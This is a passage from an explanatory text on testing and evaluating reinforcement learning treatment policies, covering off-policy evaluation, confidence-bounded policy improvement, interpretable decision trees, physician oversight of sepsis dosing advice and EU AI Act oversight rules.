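Mazouni and colleagues describe genetic algorithms that search in this way. Each algorithm starts with a set of test cases, combines and alters them, runs the policy on each new case and scores how close the policy came to failing. It saves any failures, builds the next set from the most promising cases, and repeats until the testing budget runs out. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues apply directed search to deep reinforcement learning.

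The tester also needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether a run has failed. A death is easy to recognise, but a patient may die after good treatment or survive a bad dose. *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* (2024) reports that people still make most of these judgements, which limits how many runs anyone can test. Metamorphic testing avoids part of the problem by comparing two runs whose results should be related, as the robustness and monotonicity properties used in proofs also do. For example, changing the patient's bed number shouldn't change the dose.

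### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a policy with a true failure rate of p takes n independent tests. Its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So after 1,000 passes without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A hospital that treats 10,000 patients a year could still see almost 30 failures.

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the policy will meet. A directed search deliberately breaks that assumption. If it finds five failures in 1,000 runs, the failure rate isn't necessarily 0.5%, and if it finds none, the bound doesn't apply. The bound also stops applying if developers repair each failure and rerun the same tests, because they have fitted the policy to those tests. A sensible tester uses directed search to find faults and a fresh random sample to estimate how common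 the remaining faults are.

*Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) reviews 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025 and identifies eleven main gaps, including a lack of validation in real-world applications and too few tests for fairness or for generalisation to new situations. Because the agent and its environment behave partly at random, the same test may reveal a fault on one run and miss it on the next. The studies also relied on simple tasks and underdeveloped test oracles. The field is young (57% of the studies appeared in 2023 and 2024), and a hospital can't yet assume that a method that finds an agent's faults on a benchmark will also find them on a ward.

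### Reweighting old patients

A hospital with years of records can evaluate a new policy without the simulator. Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one policy to estimate how well another would do. The most direct method is importance sampling, which gives extra weight to patients whom doctors treated as the new policy would have.

The probability of a patient's history is a product of the chances that the policy chose each dose and the chances that the patient responded as the records show. Only the first group depends on the policy. If the hospital divides the history's probability under the new policy by its probability under the doctors, the patient's responses cancel out and leave

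w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)].

Here, π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, b(a|s) is the same probability for the behaviour policy, and T is the number of decisions. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of w × R over all N patients, where R is each patient's outcome.

Suppose the doctors in the dosing example chose each dose half the time, and the hospital wants to evaluate a policy of always giving small doses. Each small dose doubles a patient's statistical weight, and any large dose makes it zero. Of 1,000 patients who start in L, about 50 receive one small dose and die. Each has a weight of 2, so they count as 100, which is how many would die after the first dose if everyone got a small one. About 135 receive a small dose, reach N, receive another and recover. Each has a weight of 4, so they count as 540,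 which is also the right number for the new policy. The hospital can calculate both figures without knowing any transition probabilities.

The method needs the probability that the doctors would choose each dose, which the hospital usually has to estimate from how often they gave it. The doctors must also have sometimes given every dose that the new policy would give. The recorded state must include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) stress in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical check can confirm this last condition, so somebody who knows the disease has to judge it.

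Small samples can give impossible estimates. Suppose that four of ten patients match the new policy. One died after a single dose and has a weight of 2, and three recovered after two doses and have a weight of 4 each. The estimated survival rate is (3 × 4) / 10 = 1.2, or 120%. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which gives 12/14 = 0.857. This estimate can't exceed 1, but it is biased in small samples. With only one matching patient, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's outcome. The bias shrinks as matching records accumulate, and most analysts accept it for the sake of more stable estimates. In the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues studied, the true value had to lie between −100 and 100, yet the estimates from unweighted importance sampling were too large by many orders of magnitude.

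### How quickly the matching patients run out

If a fixed policy agrees with the doctors on half of all decisions, and each decision is independent, a history with ten decisions matches throughout with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. A cohort of 3,855 patients would then contain about four usable histories. The expected number depends heavily on the agreement rate and the length of treatment:

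| Agreement on each decision | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 4 | fewer than 1 |
| 70% | 648 | 109 | 3 |
| 90% | 2,276 | 1,344 | 469 |
| 95% | 2,983 | 2,308 | 1,382 |

The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted patients who would carry as much information. A common formula is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

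For the four matching patients above, with weights of 2, 4, 4 and 4, the effective sample size is 14² / 52, or about 3.8. It falls much further below the actual number of patients when a few weights dominate. If one patient has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only 3.9. That one patient carries about half the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on whether they survived.

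In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues report an effective sample size of only "a few dozen" for a sepsis policy evaluated on 3,855 patients. Their 2018 study gives the average as 25 by counting every patient with a non-zero weight, and the formula above can never give a figure higher than this count. If five of those 25 patients had died, the 95% confidence interval for the death rate would be 7% to 41%, so the policy could be either excellent or terrible.

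Twenty-five patients matched, rather than the four in the simple calculation, mainly because some patients had short stays, and short histories match more easily. The matching patients averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals in intensive care, compared with 13 for the whole cohort. The estimate is therefore based on a small and unusual group of patients. Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, which is as close as a fixed policy could get to normal practice. Even then, only 167 patients matched, with an average stay of six intervals.

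A designer could reduce the number of decisions by using longer intervals. If each decision covered eight hours instead of four, and agreement at each decision stayed at a half, there would be five decisions instead of ten, and about 120 patients would match instead of four. But the longer interval would merge a dose given early with one given seven hours later. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) point out in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* that researchers routinely group patient data into fixed intervals, although the effects on safety are poorly understood.

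Another remedy is to weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps in diabetes, where every glucose reading provides a reward, because the morning's readings still count after a mismatch in the evening. It helps much less in sepsis, where the outcome that matters comes at the end.

### Using a model to fill the gaps

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for whole histories to match. It works like Q-learning, except that the target contains the value of the action that the new policy would choose, π(s′), instead of the highest value in the next state:

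target = r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)).

The evaluator fits a table or network to these targets, recalculates the targets with the new values, and repeats. To estimate survival when every dose is small, the hospital can set γ to 1 and start every value at 0. With enough records, the successive estimates for L are 0, 0.54, 0.70 and 0.78, approaching the true survival rate of 0.844. This method still uses the first step from a patient who got a small dose in L and a large one in N, whereas importance sampling would discard that patient.

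The method saves data by relying on the Markov assumption. It joins one patient's first step to another patient's second, which is valid only if the recorded state captures everything relevant about both patients. If it uses a neural network, it is also subject to the deadly triad, so the evaluation may go wrong in the same way as the agent. If the evaluator uses the same records and the same kind of network as the designer, both may overvalue the same untested dose.

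Doubly robust estimates use importance weights to correct a model. For a single decision, the estimate for each patient is

Q(s, π(s)) + w × [r − Q(s, a)].

The first term is the model's prediction for the new policy's action. The second is the model's error on the dose the patient received, multiplied by the importance weight. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of patients in N recover immediately after a small dose, when the true share is 90%. The doctors gave small doses to 50 of 100 patients, and 45 of those recovered instead of the predicted 40. Each of the 50 has a weight of 2, so the average correction is 2 × 5 / 100 = 0.1, which raises the estimate from 0.8 to the correct 0.9.

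If the model had been right, the average correction would have been zero, even with the wrong weights. The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer on average if either the model or the weights are correct. If the hospital used the wrong model and also a weight of 1.25 instead of 2, the estimate would be 0.86. For a longer treatment, the evaluator applies a correction at every decision and multiplies the weights as before. When few patients match, the corrections are noisy and the estimate relies mostly on the model. In their sepsis study, Gottesman and colleagues found that doubly robust estimates varied less than estimates from weights alone but shared the model's tendency to overestimate how well a policy would do.

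### Accepting a new policy only on strong evidence

An average may overestimate a new policy's value by chance, so Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate a lower confidence bound on that value. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, also from 2015, they use this bound to decide whether to change policies. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the current policy, and an error rate δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ.

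Suppose the current policy gives large doses in L and has a survival rate of 0.783, while the rate estimated from the records for small doses is 0.844. With an effective sample size of 25, the one-sided 95% lower bound on that estimate is about 0.72, so the hospital keeps the current policy. With 400 effective cases, the bound is about 0.81, so the hospital switches. The rule guards against a harmful change, but patients keep receiving the worse treatment until enough evidence accumulates.

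Importance weights greatly increase the amount of data needed for a useful bound. Suppose the hospital uses Hoeffding's inequality and wants a bound within 0.05 of its estimate. If it could try the policy on patients directly, about 600 would be enough. With ten decisions and even odds on each, a single weight can be as large as 1,024, and by the same calculation the hospital would need about 630 million histories. Thomas and colleagues designed a tighter bound for such skewed data, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that it still needs too much data for fields such as robotics.

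Two less demanding methods are Student's t-test, which treats the average as roughly normally distributed, and the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the records to see how much the estimate varies. Both give only approximate guarantees. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) uses the t-test but notes that weighted returns often have a long upper tail. If the hospital's sample misses the rare patients with huge weights, its estimate will tend to be too low. This is the safer error when estimating survival, but when estimating deaths it makes the policy look safer than it is.

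A hospital can get much more from its records by testing a small change. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a version of the 2015 method that mixes a learned policy with the existing one in different proportions, then returns the mixture with the highest lower bound. One mixture might follow the new policy 10% of the time and the doctors 90%. If the new policy agrees with the doctors on half of all decisions, each match multiplies a patient's weight by 1.1 and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.9. Over ten decisions, no patient's weight falls to zero, and the effective sample size is about 3,490 out of 3,855 instead of four. But the benefit shrinks to roughly a tenth, so the hospital needs a more precise estimate to detect it.

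Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects the limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. With δ at 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing, though the true risk may be lower. A hospital that plans 20 updates could set δ at 0.25% to keep the limit at 5%, but it would need more data for each update.

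### The insulin experiment

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the rule so that the user can limit a specific harm instead of overall reward. They call algorithms that provide such guarantees Seldonian. The user only has to recognise a bad outcome in the records and doesn't need to know which policies cause it.

The algorithm divides the data in two. It uses the first part to find a promising candidate policy that seems likely to pass the safety test, and the second to calculate whether the policy would increase harm. If the evidence is too weak, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution. The safety test uses separate data because a policy tends to look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

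Thomas and colleagues tested the Seldonian algorithm on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the amount of insulin to inject before each meal, and the safety condition was that low blood sugar must not become more common. For comparison, they ran a standard algorithm whose reward also penalised low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, the standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

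The standard algorithm failed even though its reward favored the right outcomes, because it chose the policy with the highest estimate regardless of uncertainty. A confidence bound can therefore prevent harm that a better reward would not. But the guarantee in this experiment is approximate because the algorithm relies on convenient statistical assumptions, and Thomas and colleagues present it as a proof of principle rather than a treatment.

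Insulin dosing also suits the method much better than sepsis does. In a later version, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, the agent makes one choice a day, setting two numbers in the formula

insulin = carbohydrates / CR + (blood glucose − target) / CF.

For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrates, a glucose reading 60 above target, a carbohydrate ratio (CR) of 10 and a correction factor (CF) of 20, the dose is 6 + 3 = 9 units. Each day's history contains one decision, so the importance weight has one factor instead of ten or more. The new policy picks CR and CF from a square with a third of the area of the original range, so about a third of the recorded days are usable. When the developers let the algorithm choose the size of the square, it shrank the square until it contained only a few days that had gone well, which shows how easily an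 optimiser can exploit a small set of records even inside a safety method. Keeping the size fixed solved the problem.

### One price history

Financial firms evaluate trading policies by back-testing, which calculates what a policy would have earned on past prices. They have far more data than most hospitals, but only one history of the market. Suppose a firm tries 1,000 policies that are no better than coin tosses at predicting whether prices will rise. Over 250 trading days, a typical policy is right on 125. The best of the 1,000 will be right on about 150 by luck, and will seem able to predict prices if the firm ignores the other 999.

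A reinforcement learning agent makes this worse because it tries many policies during training, and its designer then tries many rewards and network sizes. The usual protection is to reserve a later period for the final test, but this works only once. A firm that returns to the same period after every disappointing result is fitting the policy to that period too. Even an unused period may lack the event that matters, since ten years of calm prices contain millions of trades but no evidence of how the policy would perform in a crash.

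Past prices also don't respond to the agent's orders. Suppose a back-test has the agent buy 10,000 shares at $50.00 and sell them at $50.10, for a profit of $1,000. If its orders in a real market raise the average price it pays to $50.06 and lower the average price it receives to $50.04, it loses $200. A small investor can often ignore this effect, but a large firm has to add a model of how prices respond, and the back-test is then only as reliable as that model.

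The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other agencies, replaced the 2011 letter SR 11-7, which had been US bank supervisors' main guidance on such models. It recommends that banks test models on data and periods not used to build them, and normally validate them before first use. Validation covers checking that the design is sound, comparing outputs with real outcomes (which may include back-testing), and continuing to monitor the model. Independent experts should have enough influence to get a flawed model changed.

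The guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it. It excludes "agentic AI" without defining the term, but covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. It probably covers a Q-learning model that estimates the best price for a trader to quote, but might not cover one that places the orders itself, even though that model may need more checking. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's notice of the guidance, says that the agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI, including agentic systems.

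### From old records to a randomised trial

Each method has different weaknesses, so a cautious hospital can evaluate a policy in stages, with each stage exposing patients to more risk but providing better evidence. A retrospective estimate comes first because it harms nobody. It can rule out a policy that looks clearly worse than the doctors, and it is most informative about small departures from current practice. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to evaluate policies close to what doctors already do, and not to expect old records to reveal an excellent treatment that nobody tried.

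The agent can then run silently, receiving live data and recording recommendations that the doctors don't see. This reveals missing measurements, delayed test results and how often the agent would disagree with the doctors. It can't show whether the agent's doses would have been better, because the patients received the doctors' doses. In trading, a silent run, like a back-test, also can't show how the agent's orders would move prices, because the agent never sends them.

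In supervised use, a doctor sees each recommendation and decides whether to follow it. Real outcomes now depend on the agent and doctor together. If the doctors replaced half of the agent's large doses in L with small ones, 19.2% of patients who start in L would die instead of 21.7%, and the agent would look safer than it is. Comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with the rest is also misleading, because doctors may follow it more readily for less ill patients.

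A randomised trial solves this problem by randomly choosing which patients the agent treats. The two groups are then similar on average, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. The hospital would need about 630 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between death rates of 15.6% and 21.7% at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent were the deadlier option, about 39 more of its patients would die than if they had received small doses, so the trial needs rules for stopping early.

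Even a successful trial leaves some questions open. An average result could hide that the large dose helps sturdy patients and kills frail ones. A failure that never occurred among the agent's 630 patients could still affect nearly one patient in 200. The result applies only to the policy the hospital tested, with the patients and staff it had at the time. A hospital that retrained the agent every month would need another trial for each version, and 1,260 new patients in L might take years to arrive.

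## The case for policies that people can read and overrule

A randomised trial can show that patients do worse under an agent, but not which of its decisions cause the harm. If the policy is a short list of rules, a doctor may be able to find the bad one before it harms anybody. For example, an agent trained on records that don't show who was frail could learn the rule "large dose for every patient in L". A doctor who reads that rule can object immediately, because she knows which patients are frail.

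In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models, arguing that designers should build models for high-stakes decisions that people can inspect from the start, instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an unreadable model in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also disputed that readable models have to perform worse, at least when the inputs are meaningful measurements such as blood pressure. Pettit, Petersen and colleagues, in *Learning sparse symbolic policies for sepsis treatment*, treat interpretability as a requirement for clinical use. People who hold this view usually also want someone to have the power to overrule a decision, since even a good rule will be applied to patients its author never considered.

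### From a network to a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the state. The toy dosing network reduces exactly to a tree with one test. The tree chooses the large dose if the blood-pressure reading is about −0.952 or lower, and the small dose otherwise. Larger networks rarely reduce this neatly, so the designer has to train a tree to imitate them.

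Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Run the network's policy and collect the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action that the network chooses there.
3. Weight each state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, which is the most that a wrong choice could cost.
4. Draw a sample of states in proportion to these weights and fit a tree to it.
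5. Run the tree's policy, add the states it reaches to the collection, and repeat from step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The weights can change which dose the tree recommends. Suppose the dosing agent gives large doses in L and small doses in N, and the designer wants the smallest possible tree, which asks no questions and gives everyone the same dose. A thousand patients who start in L produce about 1,087 decisions in L and 870 in N. If every decision counts equally, the large dose matches the agent more often, so the tree would give it to everyone, and 391 of the 1,000 would die. But with a discount factor of 0.8, a wrong dose has a weight of 0.006 in L and 0.2 in N. Mistakes in N then total 174 and mistakes in L only 7, so the tree gives everyone the small dose and 156 die. That is fewer than the 217 who die under the agent, but only because the agent's reward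 was faulty.

The repetition guards against distribution shift. Small doses leave more patients in L, so the same thousand patients would now require about 1,563 decisions there. If the tree reaches states that the network never visited, the next round records the action the network would take in each of them.

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for a version of VIPER with a convex training loss, but the proof doesn't cover VIPER as used, because the loss for a decision tree isn't convex. Over T decisions, the learned policy's total reward falls short of the network's by at most roughly Tε, where ε is the average weighted error in training. DAgger, an older method, counts all disagreements with the network equally, and its bound can grow as T². Bastani and colleagues also construct a task in which a policy that errs in a single state earns nothing, while one that errs almost everywhere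 earns nearly the maximum. A high rate of agreement with the network is therefore poor evidence that a tree is a good substitute for it.

### What the trees prove and what they cost

In most of the tests, the trees matched their networks. The number of rules below is the number of endpoints in each tree.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Rules | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
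| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

A doctor could check 16 rules, but nobody will read 4,879. Some of the performance lost with a readable policy therefore comes from making the tree small enough to read. In Atari Pong, accepting a score of 20 instead of 21 reduced the tree to 127 nodes, or 64 rules. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so a better method might lose less. But *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that if a tree approximates the network badly, the extracted policy will perform poorly.

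A solver can still check a tree that is too large to read. For the 769-node Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could move before the action changed, which took under 3 seconds per state. Reluplex, applied to a neural network for the same game, took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

The toy Pong tree had a perfect score, but a solver found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found the part of the tree responsible, added one check at the top, and proved in under 5 seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not fail in this case, so the conversion to a tree had probably introduced the fault. But the conversion also made the fault easy to repair, which is an advantage over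 retraining a network without knowing whether that will remove the fault.

### Sepsis policies as trees

*From Black Box to Bedside* (Lan, Yu and Charles, 2025) applies the same idea to sepsis. Lan and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on intensive-care records, then distilled them into shallow trees that matched the networks' decisions at least 99.8% of the time. They also trained some networks to stay close to clinicians' choices. This raised agreement from 23.1% to 90.6%, and the researchers report no loss in the policy's value.

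That last result calls for caution. Over ten independent decisions, about 37% of patient histories would match a fixed policy with 90.6% agreement, but fewer than one in two million would match a policy with 23.1% agreement, so a comparison of the two policies' values would rest almost entirely on a model. The 99.8% figure measures only how faithfully the tree copies the network, including any mistakes the network makes.

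Those mistakes may look reasonable. The one-question dosing tree gives the large dose to patients with the lowest blood pressure, and a doctor could easily approve of treating the sickest patients most strongly. Only someone who knew the death rates would see that the rule causes 61 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) fits a decision tree that predicts which treatments clinicians choose, then derives candidate policies from the tree. It uses data on rheumatoid arthritis and on 11,482 patients with sepsis. If the derived policies stay close to what clinicians already do, they are unlikely to improve much on it.

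### Repairing a tree with its own counterexamples

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, show that even a tree with a high score can still fail. They selected three VIPER trees and three policies trained by another tree-based method, all with near-maximal scores on cart-pole. They confirmed the earlier proof that such trees keep the pole up for ten steps, but they couldn't prove any of the six policies safe for 200 steps. For one policy, they could prove safety for only 27 steps. Their verifier overestimates the set of reachable states, so a failed proof can be a false alarm, but they found actual failures for two of the VIPER trees. One of these trees failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 random starts would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure.

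VESPA uses these failures to retrain the policy. Its verifier starts with a box containing every possible starting state and splits it along the tree's questions, so that each piece has one action. It then calculates where each piece goes next and repeats the process. If a piece reaches an unsafe state, the verifier traces it back several steps to a region where the policy may still recover. Half of the new training episodes start in these regions, and the verifier then checks the retrained tree.

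The method worked well on a task where a car must build up speed to leave a valley. None of the original policies was safe from every starting state, but VESPA produced a policy with a full safety proof in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 when the same loop trained only from ordinary starting states. On cart-pole, VESPA raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. No run reached 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory, and the average score fell from 496 to 423.

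König and colleagues point out that such a proof requires known dynamics and covers a limited number of steps. Cart-pole has four state variables and follows known equations. The sepsis benchmark that Gross used has 47 inputs and random outcomes, so this kind of retraining is much further from use in hospitals than the trees are.

### Explanations for a policy nobody can read

A designer who wants to keep the network can add explanations to it. For a dosing agent, these might show how far the recommended dose's Q-value exceeds those of the alternatives, which measurements had the most influence, or which past patients most affected the learned values. The network still makes the decision, so the explanation helps only if it accurately describes what the network computes and the doctor uses it.

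The toy Pong tree illustrates the first problem. It imitated its network well enough to get the same perfect score, but if the designers had kept the network and offered the tree as an explanation, the tree would have predicted a loss that the network avoided. An explanation can also be faithful but unhelpful. A Q-value gap of 0.006 in L accurately describes the dosing agent's preference for the large dose, but doesn't show that the discount factor caused it.

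The evidence on whether explanations help people is discouraging. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, cite medical imaging studies in which explanations did not help physicians identify biased models. Those studies don't settle the question for treatment policies, where there is often no agreed right answer to check the advice against.

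### Reading patients instead of rules

Clinicians can also examine a policy they cannot read by reviewing how it would treat particular patients. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2021) tested this on a replication of the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy learned from intensive-care records. They selected cases in which the policy recommended unusually aggressive treatment or the model predicted a surprisingly good outcome. They then simulated each patient's course under the policy and compared the simulation with the patient's medical notes.

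One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. For patients in her recorded state, doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a substantial vasopressor dose. In some simulated courses she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, which is implausible because doctors would first wean her off them. Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died of respiratory failure. In every simulated course he survived, even though fluids and vasopressors don't treat cancer.

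Ji and colleagues then looked for the causes in the whole dataset. The records stopped after 20 four-hour steps, and the developers had connected each unfinished stay directly to the patient's survival or death within 90 days. The model has no information about which step it is on, so it learned that a stay could end abruptly at any time. If 5% of the remaining patients really left at each step and the records cut off everyone still there at step 20, a model with one constant leaving rate would estimate that rate at 7.8%.

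The aggressive doses came partly from small samples. In the surgical patient's state, only six patients had received the policy's choice, and all six survived. Of the 161 who got the doctors' usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. If both treatments had the same 92% survival rate, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. Such small samples were common: in the 100 states where the policy's choice was rarest, doctors had made that choice about six times per state on average. The usual treatment in 99 of these states included no vasopressors, but the policy recommended them in 87.

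Two patient histories had led to faults that affected much of the model. But the method selects surprising cases, so it is less likely to find a mistake that the agent shares with the doctors. It also takes time and medical expertise, which makes it better suited to redesigning a policy than to checking every dose.

### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

Festor and colleagues tested the last safeguard, the doctor at the bedside, in a simulated intensive-care ward. Each of 38 physicians saw six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart. The physician examined the patient, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, and then saw a recommendation with four kinds of explanation. The physician could then revise the doses and had to say whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. The researchers had invented all the recommendations,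 and gave each physician four safe ones and two unsafe ones with extreme under- or overdoses.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% reported for unsafe advice in the study's abstract also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Asking would probably have prevented harm in most of those cases, provided a senior doctor was available. A researcher playing a nurse tried to talk each physician out of one decision, and two junior physicians who had stopped unsafe advice then accepted it.

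The 83% rate may be lower in ordinary use. The unsafe doses were extreme, appeared in a third of all cases, and came after the physicians had already committed to a dose. The physicians were also under no time pressure. On a real ward, a doctor might see hundreds of reasonable recommendations before a bad one, and the bad one might be only slightly wrong.

In the dosing example, if doctors replaced 83% of the agent's large doses in L with small ones, deaths would fall from 217 to 170 per 1,000 patients. But a large dose in L doesn't look extreme, so doctors might stop it only as often as the physicians stopped safe advice, 29% of the time. Deaths would then fall only to 204 per 1,000. If the agent were right and the doctors wrong, stopping 29% of its recommendations would lose part of its benefit.

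Half of the physicians also provided usable eye-tracking data, which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. These 19 physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations against 704. Nearly all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that the study was too small to distinguish from chance. How useful physicians said an explanation was didn't correlate with how much they looked at it. Festor and colleagues add that the physicians did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. They may have rejected the unsafe advice mainly because it differed from the dose they had already chosen. If so, human review screens out doses that look strange,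 whether they are wrong or better than current practice.

### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, official text as of 27 July 2026) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for problems and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The system must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

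The Act doesn't require the policy itself to be readable. A company selling a deep Q-network could try to meet its interpretation requirement with explanations like those in the simulated ward, even though the physicians there showed no clear sign of relying on them. The power to refuse a decision also doesn't help much when an agent sends thousands of trading orders a minute, because a person can at most inspect the rules beforehand or stop the whole system.

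The EU has also postponed these duties. The high-risk requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, so it probably applies to a dosing agent sold as a medical device.

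## Can patient records reveal a wrong treatment policy?

Doctors can overrule bad advice only if they notice it, so a hospital would rather find a policy's faults before any patient receives the doses it recommends. Researchers disagree about whether old patient records are enough to find them. Sepsis is a good test case because researchers have been training treatment policies on intensive-care records for about a decade, and critics have examined several of those policies closely.

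### The AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), and Jeter, Josef and colleagues describe how it works in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). The developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and assigned the measurements from each step to one of 750 states. They sorted each treatment into five dose levels, which gives 25 combinations. They then used the records to estimate how likely a patient in each state was to move to every other state after each combination. The table of estimates has 750 × 25 × 750 entries, about 14 million, which is far more than the number of steps in the records.

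The AI Clinician uses policy iteration rather than Q-learning. Policy iteration starts with any policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches to the best action in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Q-learning would approach the same policy if it drew endless samples from the same table, so an error in the table would distort the results of both methods.

The reward is 100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if the patient dies. Without discounting, a policy's expected return therefore corresponds to a death rate. For example, if 40% of patients die, the expected return is 60 − 40 = 20.

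*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* reports that the treatments the system selected had, on average, a reliably higher value than those the doctors chose. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the system's. Imperial College London announced the results under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

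The finding that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the policy's is weaker evidence for the policy than it sounds. Suppose 1,000 patients share one recorded state, but doctors at the bedside can see that 200 of them are much sicker, and give those 200 a high dose and the rest a low dose. If 40% of the sicker patients and 10% of the others die, a policy that recommends the low dose for everyone in that state will match the doctors' doses in the group with 10% mortality. Mortality is then lowest where the doses match, even if more of the sicker patients would have died on the low dose.

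### Doing nothing scored better than the doctors

The AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions of their model and estimated the value of several policies in each, including one that never gave any drugs. Jeter and colleagues noticed in the published results that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most versions. Hardly anyone believes that septic patients would do better without fluids or vasopressors, so the evaluation was probably at fault.

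Part of the explanation may be how importance sampling handles patients whom the new policy would have treated differently. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, notes that Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted version. Suppose that doctors in the dosing example always gave a large dose in L and a small one in N, and that the hospital wants to evaluate a policy of always giving small doses. Every patient who enters L gets a large dose and no longer matches the policy. The only complete matches are patients who arrived in N and recovered after one small dose, so the estimated survival rate is 100%. The true rate for patients who start in L is 84.4%. The estimate would still be 100% for a policy that left every patient in L untreated, even if all of them died, because the records include no untreated patients in L.

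Real doctors vary their treatment, so the distortion is smaller in practice. But only about a third of the patients in the study ever received a vasopressor, and the rest were mostly less ill. A policy without drugs best matches this second group.

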